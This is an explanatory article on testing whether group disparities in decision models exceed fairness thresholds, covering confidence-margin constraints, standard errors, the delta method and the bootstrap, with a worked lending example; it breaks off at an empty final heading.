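# Testing Whether a Disparity Exceeds a Fairness Threshold: Constraints That Use Standard Errors

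## What is a fairness threshold, and why can an estimate fall on the wrong side of it?

A fairness threshold is a limit on how far the results of a decision model may differ between groups of people. Employers use such models to shortlist candidates, and banks use them to approve loans. People who check a model for discrimination usually compute one number for the difference between two groups and compare it with a limit chosen in advance as a matter of policy, such as 0.05. The measured difference is an estimate based on the people who happened to be in the data, and data on other people would have given a different number. The estimate can therefore fall above or below the limit by chance.

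A protected group is one that law or policy shields from discrimination, for instance on grounds of race, sex or age. Its outcomes are compared with those of a reference group, and practice differs on who belongs to that group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group with everybody outside it. *Common fairness metrics*, a documentation page for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, compares the group with the highest rate with the group with the lowest. The same model can show different disparities under these two conventions, so a threshold means little until whoever sets it has said which comparison it applies to.

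An invented lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications, and checks it on 2,000 recent applicants. Of these, 1,400 belong to the reference group, and the model approved 700 of them, a rate of 0.50. The other 600 belong to a protected group, and the model approved 258 of them, a rate of 0.43. The measured gap is 0.07, or seven percentage points, which is above the 0.05 that the lender's policy allows.

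### Four disparity measures

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. For the lender, this is the approval rate. The difference between the two groups' selection rates is the 0.07 above, and the protected group's rate divided by the reference group's is 0.86.

Of two disparities, the one with the smaller difference can have the more unequal ratio. Approval rates of 0.10 and 0.05 differ by only 0.05, but one is half the other. Rates of 0.90 and 0.75 have a ratio of 0.83, although they differ by 0.15, three times as much. Ferrara and colleagues restate the four-fifths rule, an American rule about ratios, as a limit of 0.2 on the difference. The two limits coincide only when the higher rate is 1.

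Unlike the selection rate, the true positive rate takes into account whether decisions were right. Among people who merited a favourable decision, it is the share who received one. For a lender, these people are the applicants who would repay. Fairness researchers call equality of true positive rates "equal opportunity". The true positive rate is harder to estimate than the selection rate because a lender never observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The estimate is also less certain because it leaves out everyone who would have defaulted and so rests on fewer people.

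Credit analysts also use a measure called Information Value (IV). *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) applies it to demographic groups. For each category of a variable, the difference between the two groups' shares in that category is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of those shares, and IV is the sum of these products.

In the table, r and p are the selection rates of the reference and protected groups. In the last row, rᵢ and pᵢ are the shares of each group that fall in category i, where the categories are "approved" and "refused".

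| Disparity measure | Formula | Value when the groups are equal | Lender's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | r − p | 0 | 0.07 |
| Ratio of selection rates | p / r | 1 | 0.86 |
| Difference in true positive rates | reference rate − protected rate | 0 | unknown without repayment data |
| Information Value | Σ (rᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(rᵢ / pᵢ) | 0 | 0.020 |

### Hard thresholds and the people who set them

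A hard threshold, written ε, is a limit on the measured disparity. A model passes if its disparity is at or below ε and fails if it is above. (For a ratio the direction reverses, and the model fails when the ratio is too low.) The result does not depend on how far the disparity exceeds ε or on how much data was used to measure it.

When a gap is close to the threshold, a very small change can move it to the other side. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, audited fixed models while varying only how the hardware did its arithmetic. In one income-prediction task, weighted to represent the surveyed population, the gap between men and women was 0.04999, so the model passed at a threshold of 0.05. When the graphics processor rounded numbers more coarsely, the gap became 0.0501 and the same model failed.

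The best-known fairness threshold comes from US employment law. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 2024), first issued in 1978, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow that a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and that a smaller one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or at the same procedure used elsewhere. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, according to The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

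When software developers borrow the 0.8 threshold, they leave out much of this context. Fairlearn's documentation warns against this and says the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law. The lender's ratio of 0.86 would pass the four-fifths rule, but the rule was written for employment, not lending.

Elsewhere, the analyst often chooses the limit. Zhang and Chu chose 0.05 and call it "a diagnostic criterion, not a fairness standard". Sudjianto and Burakov also use 0.05 in a worked example, but as a limit on Information Value, which is on a different scale. When they fit models under a limit on the Information Value of the model's scores, they try limits from 0.1 to 3.0 and expect most practical applications to fall between 0.5 and 2.0.

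Whether the lender passes depends on which measure and limit are chosen. A gap of 0.07 fails a limit of 0.05 but passes a limit of 0.10. The ratio passes the four-fifths limit, and an Information Value of 0.020 passes a limit of 0.05. Once someone has chosen a limit, statistical methods can measure how well the data support the verdict, but they can't determine whether that limit is the right one.

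### Sampling error in the lender's data

The gap among the 2,000 applicants in the lender's file is exactly 0.07. Any conclusion the lender draws from it about the model is uncertain, because the model will also be used on other applicants. The population is all the applicants of this kind whom the model might score, and the true gap is the gap across all of them. The 2,000 applicants are a sample from that population. Their gap of 0.07 is a point estimate of the true gap, and the difference between the two is the sampling error.

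The sampling error in a particular case can't be observed without knowing the true gap, but its typical size follows from the approval rates and the number of people in each group. If the model had approved 270 protected applicants instead of 258, their approval rate would have been 0.45, the gap would have been exactly 0.05, and the model would have passed. The number of approvals among 600 applicants typically differs from its expected value by about the same amount, 12, when the model stays the same and only the applicants change. The number of approvals in the reference group also varies. Together, the variation in both groups gives the gap a standard error of about 0.024, which is the typical distance between the point estimate and the true gap due to sampling alone.

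If the true gap were 0.05 and the lender could repeatedly draw new sets of 2,000 applicants, the estimates would cluster around 0.05 in the bell shape of a normal distribution. About two-thirds of them would lie within one standard error, between 0.026 and 0.074, and about 95% within 1.96 standard errors, between roughly 0.002 and 0.098.

The lender can apply the same reasoning to its one sample by computing a confidence interval. The usual 95% interval is the point estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.07 ± 0.047, or from about 0.023 to 0.117. The 95% describes the method, not this particular interval. If the lender computed an interval this way from each of many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The lender's interval includes gaps well within the policy and gaps more than twice the limit.

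### How often a hard threshold gives the wrong verdict

Suppose the true gap is exactly 0.05, the largest the lender's policy allows. The model should pass, but the estimates scatter evenly around 0.05, so the lender will get an estimate above the limit and flag the model about half the time. More data do not help, because a larger sample narrows the scatter but leaves it centred on the limit.

A model is less likely to fail if its true gap is somewhat below the threshold, say 0.03. It fails only if the estimate overshoots the true gap by more than 0.02, which is 0.83 of a standard error. A normal distribution has about 20% of its area beyond that point, so with 2,000 applicants the lender flags this compliant model about one time in five. Declaring a violation when the true disparity is within the threshold is called a false flag.

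The opposite mistake is to miss a violation. By the same arithmetic, a model with a true gap of 0.07, which breaks the policy, passes about one time in five.

The next table gives the chance that the lender flags the model at four sample sizes, with the same mix of groups and similar approval rates. The standard error halves each time the number of applicants quadruples.

| Applicants | Standard error | True gap 0.03 | True gap 0.05 | True gap 0.07 |
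|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.048 | 34% | 50% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 0.024 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 8,000 | 0.012 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 32,000 | 0.006 | under 0.1% | 50% | over 99.9% |

So a large sample makes a wrong verdict unlikely when a model's true gap is far from the limit, but it helps much less when the gap is close to it. Zhang and Chu had such a close case with 20,000 records, ten times as many as the lender had. They used a language model to classify people as employed or not, and the selection rates of men and women differed by 0.0567, which exceeds a limit of 0.05. The 95% interval ran from 0.043 to 0.070, so the data were also compatible with a true gap within the limit.

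How often these mistakes occur depends on where the true gaps lie, which is known only in simulations. Fan and Wang (2026) simulated audits in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* and found that acting on the observed gap alone gave a false-alarm rate of 37% and a missed-bias rate of 16%. These figures are rough at best. A different mix of true gaps and group sizes would change both, and the same comparison lists a missed-bias rate of 0.46% for a policy of always intervening, when it should be zero. Still, both kinds of error were common in the simulation, as in the lender's arithmetic.

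### The same gap in a group of 10 and a group of 10,000

Ferrara and colleagues object that a fixed threshold treats a subgroup of 10 people the same as one of 10,000. For example, suppose the lender knows that the reference group's approval rate is exactly 0.50 and observes a rate of 0.40 in a protected group. The gap is 0.10, twice the limit.

If the protected group has 10 members, the model approved four. A model that approved both groups at the same true rate of 0.50 would approve four or fewer out of 10 about 38% of the time. An exact 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.24 to 0.38, using binomial probabilities because the bell curve is a poor approximation for a group this small. The data are compatible with anything from a sizeable advantage for the protected group to a large disadvantage.

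If the protected group has 10,000 members, the model approved 4,000 of them. Under equal treatment we would expect 5,000 approvals, give or take about 50, so the shortfall of 1,000 is about twenty times the typical variation from chance. The interval for the disparity runs from 0.09 to 0.11, and every value in it breaks the policy.

The hard threshold gives the same result in both cases. This is almost unavoidable in the small group, where a single decision moves the gap by 0.10 and no value between 0 and 0.10 is possible. Fairlearn's code sample shows the same effect with 18 made-up records in three groups, where the difference in selection rates is 0.25. The smallest group has four members, three of whom were selected. If one fewer had been selected, all three rates would be 0.50 and the difference would be zero.

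Some groups are too small for any disparity, however large, to be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many unfavourable decisions a group must receive before the evidence that it is worse off than others is significant at the 5% level. If half of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of 10 must receive at least nine. If 90% are unfavourable, the smallest group that can reach significance has 35 members, and all 35 must receive unfavourable decisions.

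## How does a constraint with a confidence margin work?

A constraint with a confidence margin uses both the measured disparity and its standard error, so two models with the same measured disparity can get different verdicts if one was evaluated on data from far more people.

Sudjianto and Burakov proposed a constraint of this kind for credit models in September 2025. Their disparity measure is Information Value (IV), and the hard rule is IV ≤ ε. They replace it with a requirement that the IV lies within the limit with high probability:

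P(IV ≤ ε) ≥ 95%

To check this in practice, they approximate it with the normal distribution:

IV + z × SE ≤ ε

In the first line, IV is the true value, which nobody observes. In the second line, IV is the estimate from the data. SE is the standard error of that estimate, and z is 1.645 for a confidence level of 95%.

### Deriving the margin for any disparity measure

Sudjianto and Burakov state the second formula without deriving it. The derivation is short and applies to any disparity measure, not only IV. Let D be the true disparity and d its estimate.

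1. In a large sample, the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution centred on D, with the SE as its standard deviation. So (d − D) / SE approximately follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. The standard normal distribution has 95% of its area above −1.645. In 95% of samples, therefore, (d − D) / SE ≥ −1.645.
3. Rearranging gives D ≤ d + 1.645 × SE. The right-hand side is an upper confidence bound, and in 95% of samples it is at or above the true disparity.
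4. Now let the model pass only if this bound is at or below ε. Whenever the bound holds, a model that passes has a true disparity within the limit. A model whose true disparity exceeds ε can pass only in the other 5% of samples.

For a ratio, where low values are the bad ones, the signs reverse: the lower bound must be at or above the limit.

The 95% in this derivation is how often the method works over repeated samples. Sudjianto and Burakov's first formula instead assigns a probability to the true disparity, which requires a further assumption, discussed below.

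### Testing for compliance and testing for a violation

Sudjianto and Burakov illustrate the constraint with an IV of 0.066 for gender, a standard error of 0.0069 and a limit of 0.05. The estimate is 0.016 above the limit, or 2.32 standard errors. About 99% of a standard normal distribution lies below 2.32, so they give the probability that the true IV exceeds the limit as 98.9%. (The printed inputs give 99.0%, a difference that rounding could explain.) They call this result "high confidence of violation", whereas the hard rule would have recorded only a violation.

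This calculation differs from the one in their formula. The formula is a compliance test, in which the analyst adds the margin to the estimate and the model passes only if the sum is at or below the limit. The example is a violation test, because the authors are looking for evidence that the true IV is over the limit. The analyst therefore subtracts the margin and declares a violation only if the estimate minus z × SE is above the limit.

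In the example both calculations point the same way. The margin is 1.645 × 0.0069, or 0.011, so the upper bound is 0.077 and the lower bound is 0.055. Both are above 0.05. The feature fails the compliance test, and the violation test also finds a violation. (This depends on the standard error. According to PyPI's *FastWoe* page, which documents a library the authors use, a formula like theirs understates it by about half, and doubling it would bring the lower bound down to 0.043.)

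The difference matters when the estimate is closer to the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov also mention a violation with only 55% confidence, which they would treat more cautiously. With the same standard error, that confidence corresponds to an estimate of about 0.051, which fails their formula just as 0.066 does. An estimate of 0.045 is inside the limit, and the same method gives it only a 23% probability of violation, but it also fails because adding the margin brings it to 0.056. A feature fails the formula whenever this probability exceeds 5%, so anyone who programs the formula as a pass/fail rule and reads every failure as a violation will flag many features and models that probably comply.

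### Pass, violation or borderline

An analyst who applies both tests gets one of three outcomes. The two tests can't both succeed, because the upper bound is never below the lower bound.

| Outcome | Condition | IV example (limit 0.05) | Lender (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | estimate + z × SE ≤ ε | no: 0.077 | no: 0.110 |
| Violation | estimate − z × SE > ε | yes: 0.055 | no: 0.030 |
| Borderline | ε lies between the two bounds | no | yes |

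The lender's estimated gap is 0.07 and its standard error is about 0.024, so the margin is 0.040 and the bounds are 0.030 and 0.110. The limit lies between them, so the result is borderline. The estimate is 0.83 standard errors above the limit, which corresponds to a probability of about 80% on the side of violation, well short of 95%. With this amount of data, the measured gap would have to be above 0.090 to establish a violation and at most 0.010 to pass.

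The next table gives the chance of each outcome for models with different true gaps, using the lender's 2,000 applicants and the same standard error throughout.

| True gap | Pass | Borderline | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 21% | 79% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.07 | 0.7% | 79% | 21% |
| 0.10 | under 0.1% | 34% | 66% |

When the true gap is 0.03, the violation test flags the model less than one time in a hundred, compared with one time in five under the hard threshold. But the margin also leaves many cases undecided. Even a model that approves both groups at the same rate passes only about two-thirds of the time. If the lender had fewer than about 1,300 applicants, the margin alone would exceed 0.05, so even a model with a measured gap of zero would not pass.

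The same rule can also separate models that look identical under a hard threshold. In a later article, *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) compare an IV of 0.048 ± 0.001 with one of 0.048 ± 0.020. Both estimates are under the 0.05 threshold, but with the margin added, the first still passes and the second is borderline. This holds whether the ± is one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval.

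Anterior, a company that sells software to help US health insurers with prior authorization, has used a three-outcome rule on real decisions. In prior authorization, an insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to cover it. The software recommends either approval or review by a person. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, compared its recommendations with the decisions of trained nurses in 7,166 cases and counted each disagreement as an error. They then compared error rates between groups, with a tolerance of five percentage points in either direction. If the 95% interval for the difference lay wholly inside the tolerance, they found no meaningful disparity. If it lay wholly outside, they would have declared one. If it crossed either edge, the result was inconclusive.

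For sex, age and socioeconomic status, the intervals lay inside the tolerance. For example, the error rates of women and men differed by half a point, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.65 points. Race was harder to judge because only 920 records stated it. The first interval for race, from −4.82 to 3.68 points, was just inside the tolerance and would have passed under the written rule. Selvaraj and colleagues nevertheless called the evidence inconclusive because their test had only a 51% chance of detecting a five-point difference. When they adjusted for the medical guideline that applied to each case and for one other patient characteristic, the interval extended beyond the tolerance.

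They also report each interval's width as a percentage of the tolerance's width. For sex, the adjusted figures were between 22% and 26%. For race, they were between 102% and 107%, so the intervals were too wide to fit inside the tolerance whatever the estimate was.

### Which mistake each test limits

The compliance test limits the chance of passing a model that breaks the policy, while the violation test limits the chance of flagging a model that complies. In a borderline case, the choice of test therefore decides whether the model stays in use. The model with the gap of 0.07 stays if the lender's policy allows a model unless someone establishes a violation, but not if the policy requires evidence of compliance first.

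Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, call the violation test "violation certification" and explain why its error rate should be set at the threshold, ε. Every true disparity from zero up to ε is acceptable, so false flags have to be rare across that whole range. They are most likely when the true disparity is exactly ε, so a test with a 5% false-flag rate there has a lower rate at every smaller disparity. In the table of the lender's outcomes, the rate is 5% at a true gap of 0.05 and 0.7% at 0.03.

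Tang and colleagues compute their lower bound with empirical likelihood instead, which does not require a separate estimate of the standard error. They interpret the bound in the same way, but also distinguish the case where it is above zero but not above the limit. The data then support the existence of a disparity but are not strong enough to show that it is too large. The lender's lower bound of 0.030 falls in this range.

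Researchers disagree about which mistake is worse. Tang and colleagues point to the regulatory and organisational costs of a false declaration. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) consider it worse to wrongly certify that a model performs adequately for a group than to wrongly flag the group, so they hold certificates to a stricter standard. Their flags are violation tests, based on a p-value of 1 − Φ((estimate − ε) / SE), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x. For a single group, the p-value is below 0.05 exactly when the lower bound is above ε. They applied their method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, they looked for groups that the tool had labelled high-risk at a rate more than five percentage points above the average, and they flagged nearly every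 group of people under 25.

Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after a model is flagged. If the flag only starts an investigation, a false one wastes some staff time, but if the lender has to withdraw the model, the loss is much larger.

For early warnings, Tang and colleagues accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations. With the settings in their simulations, the more sensitive of their two screening tests raises an alert in 12.6% of large samples when the true disparity is exactly at the limit. When the true disparity is 0.83 standard errors above the limit, as it would be for the lender if the true gap were 0.07, their formulas give this screening test a detection rate of about 32%, compared with 21% for the violation test.

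The ordinary violation test with a smaller z of 1.15 has the same 12.6% false alarm rate at the limit as the screening test, but it detects this violation more often, about 37% of the time. The screening test does worse because one of its components compares two random halves of the same group, and so triggers an alert in about 5% of samples regardless of the disparity.

### One-sided and two-sided multiples

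The multiples 1.645 and 1.96 both correspond to 95% confidence. An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors leaves out 2.5% of the normal distribution at each end, while a single bound at 1.645 standard errors leaves out 5% at one end. Each fairness test uses a single bound because only an error in one direction could make its verdict wrong, so the multiple for a 5% error rate is 1.645. An analyst who uses 1.96 is testing at 97.5% confidence.

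The lender's result is borderline with either multiple, but the choice would matter for an IV of 0.062 with Sudjianto and Burakov's standard error. That estimate is 1.74 standard errors above the limit, so it would be a violation with the smaller multiple and borderline with the larger one.

Sudjianto and Burakov's notation makes the one-sided and two-sided multiples easy to confuse because it uses α in two ways. In their formula for a confidence interval, α is the permitted error rate and the multiple is two-sided, while in the fairness constraint α is the confidence level and the multiple is one-sided. An auditor should state the multiple as well as the percentage.

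Applying both tests still keeps the chance of a wrong verdict to at most 5%. Each test has an error probability of at most 5%, and only one of them can be wrong, because a false violation requires a true disparity within the limit and a false pass requires one over it. The two one-sided 95% bounds together form an ordinary 90% interval. Selvaraj and colleagues used 95% intervals, which are stricter.

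### What a "98.9% probability of violation" means

The true disparity is a fixed number, and repeating the audit on new applicants would not change it. It either exceeds the limit or it doesn't, so a 98.9% probability that it exceeds the limit needs an interpretation, and two are possible.

On the Bayesian interpretation, the probability measures how strongly someone should believe that the disparity exceeds the limit. The calculation starts from a prior distribution, which describes what they believed before they saw the data. A flat prior treats all values as equally plausible. After the data come in, their beliefs about D then follow a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with the SE as its standard deviation. The probability of compliance is

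P(D ≤ ε) = Φ((ε − d) / SE)

This probability is at least 95% exactly when (ε − d) / SE is at least 1.645, that is, when d + 1.645 × SE ≤ ε. So with a flat prior, the two formulas are equivalent. Sudjianto and Burakov mention no prior when they introduce the constraint.

The other interpretation uses a p-value and needs no prior. If the true IV were exactly 0.05, the probability of an estimate of 0.066 or more would be about 1%, and the reported 98.9% is roughly one minus this p-value. For the lender, a true gap of exactly 0.05 would produce an estimate of 0.07 or more about 20% of the time, and one minus that is the 80% given above. The percentage here describes how unusual the data would be if the model were exactly at the limit, not the chance that the model breaks the policy. The American Statistical Association warned in 2016 that "p-values do not measure the probability that the studied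 hypothesis is true".

The two calculations give the same number because the one-sided p-value equals the Bayesian probability of the hypothesis being tested if the data are normal with a known variance and the prior is flat, as Shi and Yin (2018) show in *P-value*. For a difference between two proportions, such as two approval rates, the match is approximate. In their simulations with 20 to 500 people per group, the two numbers were always close, and the differences shrank as the groups grew. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) includes a test of whether a proportion exceeds one half, in which both numbers are 0.0179. If the lender starts from a flat prior on each approval rate separately, the probability of a violation is 79%, almost the same as the 80% from the simpler formula.

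But a flat prior is an assumption, and it can have a large effect when there is a moderate amount of data. Suppose the lender had audited many similar models and found that their true gaps were spread around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02. With that prior, the same 2,000 applicants would give a probability of violation of about 26% instead of 80%, even though the estimate, standard error and p-value are unchanged. Someone who reports an "80% probability of violation" should therefore say that it assumes a flat prior, or report the p-value as a p-value instead.

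For IV, a flat prior also gives weight to negative values, which are impossible. This makes no practical difference in Sudjianto and Burakov's example, where the estimate is more than nine standard errors above zero, but it could matter for a feature with an IV close to zero.

### What Sudjianto and Burakov tested

The experiments in the 2025 paper do not test the constraint with the margin. Sudjianto and Burakov generated 20,000 synthetic loan records with seven predictive features, a default rate of about 15% and a protected attribute that splits the records 30% to 70%. They first compared three ways of building a credit model from these features, without a fairness constraint. All three predicted default about equally well.

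In the second experiment, they chose the coefficients of a credit score to separate defaulters from other borrowers as strongly as possible, as measured by IV, while keeping the IV of the scores between the two demographic groups within a limit. They applied this limit as a hard rule, IV ≤ ε, to the estimate without any standard error. They solved the problem for nine values of ε and found that tighter limits made the score less predictive. Because the experiment used the hard rule, its results don't show how often the version with a margin gives the right verdict.

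The results use the standard error only in a ratio for a single feature, the mortgage amount. The numerator is the feature's IV for predicting default minus k standard errors, and the denominator is its IV between demographic groups plus k standard errors. When k is set for 99% confidence, the ratio falls below 1, and the paper concludes that it can no longer be said with high confidence that the feature's predictive value outweighs its harm to fairness. The ratio does not involve ε, so it does not test the constraint either.

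The 95% figure could have been tested directly by generating many synthetic datasets with a known true IV, applying the constraint to each and counting the wrong verdicts. Without such a test, support for the figure rests on the derivation and its two assumptions, that the estimate is roughly normal and that the standard error is right.

In their 2026 article, Burakov and Sudjianto moved to real data, a sample of about 52,000 loan applications from the lender Home Credit, and were more cautious about what the method can decide. They plot the IV of eight features between men and women with 95% intervals and draw a line at 0.05, which they call a reference level, not a regulatory standard. They also write that the uncertainty estimate does not turn a fairness question into an automated pass or fail. The applicant's type of income is furthest above the line, with an IV of 0.35, partly because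 pensioners make up 29.7% of the women and 15.0% of the men. Burakov and Sudjianto leave it to governance and legal judgement whether a credit score may use such a feature.

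## How is the standard error of a disparity measure calculated?

A disparity measure combines two or more rates, and its standard error depends on the sampling error in each. The calculation is short for a difference between two rates. For ratios and Information Value (IV), analysts use the delta method, which converts the standard errors of the rates into a standard error for almost any smooth function of them. When no formula is available, they can use the bootstrap, which estimates the standard error by resampling the data.

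In the table, n_r and n_p are the numbers of people in the reference and protected groups, and the bounds are one-sided 95% bounds. The true positive rates come from invented repayment data described below.

| Disparity measure | Standard error | Lender's estimate | Lender's SE | Lender's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | √( r(1 − r)/n_r + p(1 − p)/n_p ) | 0.07 | 0.024 | 0.030 and 0.110 |
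| Ratio of selection rates | √( (1 − r)/(n_r × r) + (1 − p)/(n_p × p) ), on the log scale | 0.86 | 0.054 | 0.79 and 0.94 |
| Difference in true positive rates | as for selection rates, but counting only people who would repay | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.022 and 0.118 |
| Information Value | about 2 × √( IV × (1/n_r + 1/n_p) ) | 0.020 | 0.014 | below 0 and 0.042 |

### Difference in selection rates

If we write 1 for each approval and 0 for each refusal, a group's approval rate is the average of these numbers. If the true rate is r, a single decision has variance r(1 − r), and the average of n independent decisions has variance r(1 − r)/n. The standard error of the approval rate is the square root of the average's variance, √(r(1 − r)/n).

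The two groups contain different people, so their sampling errors are independent. The variance of the gap is then the sum of the two variances, even though the gap itself is a difference, because an error in either rate can push the gap up or down:

SE(r − p) = √( r(1 − r)/n_r + p(1 − p)/n_p )

The true rates are unknown, so the analyst uses the observed rates in the formula. For the lender, the reference group contributes 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,400 = 0.000179 and the protected group contributes 0.43 × 0.57 / 600 = 0.000409. The sum is 0.000587, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0242.

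The smaller group accounts for about 70% of this variance. Even with an unlimited number of reference applicants, the lender's standard error would fall only to 0.020. To get a noticeably more precise estimate, the lender needs more protected applicants.

Many textbook tests use one pooled approval rate for both groups, which for the lender is 958 out of 2,000, or 0.479. Pooling suits a test of whether the two rates are equal, but not a test against a limit of 0.05, because the rates differ at that limit. The choice makes little difference for the lender, whose pooled standard error is 0.0244.

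A more serious mistake is to add the variances when the two groups overlap, as they do if the auditor compares the protected group with the whole population, an option that Ferrara and colleagues mention. The protected group's rate of 0.43 is 0.049 below the overall rate of 0.479. Adding the variances of these two rates gives a standard error of 0.023, which is too large because the 600 protected applicants are counted in both rates. The reference group makes up 70% of applicants, so the gap from the overall rate is always 0.7 times the gap from the reference group. The correct standard error is therefore 0.7 × 0.0242, or 0.017.

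The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. If some people applied several times, the file contains less information than the same number of independent decisions would, and the true standard error is usually larger than the formula gives.

### True and false positive rates

The same formula works for true positive rates, but n counts only the people who merited a favourable decision.

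Suppose the lender could find out which applicants would repay, and these were 1,000 reference applicants and 400 protected applicants. The model approved 600 and 212 of them, so the true positive rates are 0.60 and 0.53. The gap is again 0.07, but its variance is 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 400 = 0.000863, and its standard error is 0.029 instead of 0.024.

A false positive rate is the share of people approved among those who would default. Here it is 100 out of 400, or 0.25, in the reference group and 46 out of 200, or 0.23, in the protected group. These groups are smaller still, and the gap of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.037. Ferrara and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where their intervals were wider for true positive rates than for selection rates in both COMPAS and Adult, a census dataset.

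Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, write the variance of a true positive rate differently, dividing by the number of people in the group and then by the share of them who are actual positives. The result is the same because the product of these two numbers is the number of actual positives. Their version is convenient for planning, when an auditor knows roughly what share of applicants repay but has not yet collected data.

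Singh and colleagues also cover precision, the share of favourable decisions that turn out to be right. A lender can observe this measure because it sees whether the people it approved repay. In the example, 600 of 700 approved reference applicants and 212 of 258 approved protected applicants would repay, so the precisions are 0.857 and 0.822. Each group's variance is precision × (1 − precision), divided by the number approved, and the gap of 0.035 has a standard error of 0.027. The table in the tutorial has the true positive rate where precision belongs in this formula, which would give the lender a standard error of 0.036, a third too large.

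None of these formulas accounts for errors in the outcomes. If the lender guesses which refused applicants would have repaid, a wrong guess can shift the estimated gap, and the standard error does not include that shift.

### The delta method

Most other disparity measures are curved functions of the rates. The delta method approximates the curve with its tangent at the observed value. If a rate is off by a small amount e, a function f of that rate is off by about f′ × e, where f′ is the slope of f. The standard error of f is therefore about |f′| times the standard error of the rate.

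For the ratio of selection rates, analysts usually work with the logarithm, ln(p/r) = ln p − ln r. A ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its estimates are lopsided, and taking the logarithm makes them more symmetric. The logarithm also turns the ratio into a difference, so the variances of the two terms add.

The slope of ln p is 1/p. Multiplying the variance of the protected group's rate, p(1 − p)/n_p, by the square of this slope gives (1 − p)/(n_p × p). The same step for the reference group gives

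SE(ln(p/r)) = √( (1 − p)/(n_p × p) + (1 − r)/(n_r × r) )

The denominators are the numbers of approvals, 258 and 700. The lender's variance is therefore 0.57/258 + 0.50/700 = 0.00292, and the standard error is 0.054. The logarithm of 0.86 is −0.151, and subtracting and adding 1.645 × 0.054 gives bounds of −0.240 and −0.062. The exponentials of these bounds are 0.79 and 0.94.

The lender's estimated ratio is therefore above four-fifths, but we can't conclude with 95% confidence that the true ratio is, because 0.80 lies between the bounds. On the log scale, the estimate is 1.34 standard errors above the limit, which corresponds to about 91% confidence. Applying the delta method to the ratio instead of its logarithm gives a standard error of 0.047 and bounds of 0.78 and 0.94. The two approaches differ more when there are few approvals.

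Ferrara and colleagues prove a general version that covers all of these measures at once. Sort the n people in the sample into categories that do not overlap, with true shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and let φ be a smooth function of the shares. In large samples the estimate of φ is approximately normal, with

SE = √( VᵀΣV / n )

V is the list of slopes of φ with respect to each share, and Σ is a matrix that describes how the observed shares vary together. Σ has sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on the diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries are negative because a person in one category can't also be in another. If we assign each person the slope of their category, VᵀΣV is the variance of those slopes across people.

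For the lender there are four categories:

| Category | Share of the 2,000 applicants | Slope of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, approved | 0.350 | 0.714 |
| Reference, refused | 0.350 | −0.714 |
| Protected, approved | 0.129 | −1.900 |
| Protected, refused | 0.171 | 1.433 |

The average slope, weighted by the shares, is zero, and the average squared slope is 1.174. Dividing 1.174 by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0242. The result is the same as before, even though this calculation accounts for the lender not choosing how many people from each group would apply.

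The true shares are unknown, so the analyst again uses the observed ones. Ferrara and colleagues show that this is valid in large samples. The theorem requires that φ be smooth near the true shares and that its slopes not cancel out. Both conditions hold for the lender's gap, but the second fails for Information Value when its true value is zero.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the algebra with computation. The lender would follow three steps:

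1. Draw 2,000 records at random from its own file, putting each record back before drawing the next, so that some applicants appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the disparity in this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps, say, 2,000 times.

The standard deviation of the 2,000 results is the bootstrap standard error, and their 5th and 95th percentiles can serve as one-sided bounds. With this many repetitions, the bootstrap standard error is typically within about 2% of the value that unlimited repetitions would give. If the lender resampled each group separately, that value would equal the 0.0242 from the formula.

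Ferrara and colleagues compared the two methods on the Adult dataset, where the favourable prediction is an income above $50,000. For a group of 1,522 Black people, the formula gave a 95% interval from −0.130 to −0.097 for the difference from everyone else, and the bootstrap gave −0.130 to −0.098. For 210 white women over 65, the intervals were −0.182 to −0.123 and −0.178 to −0.118. They conclude that for groups of moderate size or larger, the bootstrap takes more computation without being more accurate. For very small groups, it has the same faults as the formula.

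The bootstrap is more useful when the measure has no standard formula or the analysis has several steps. For instance, Sudjianto and Burakov let an algorithm choose the boundaries between a variable's categories before they calculate its IV. Other data would have produced other boundaries, and the usual formulas don't account for this. Rerunning the algorithm on every bootstrap sample includes that variation in the standard error. If some people applied several times, the analyst should resample people rather than applications and keep each person's applications together.

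### The published standard error for Information Value

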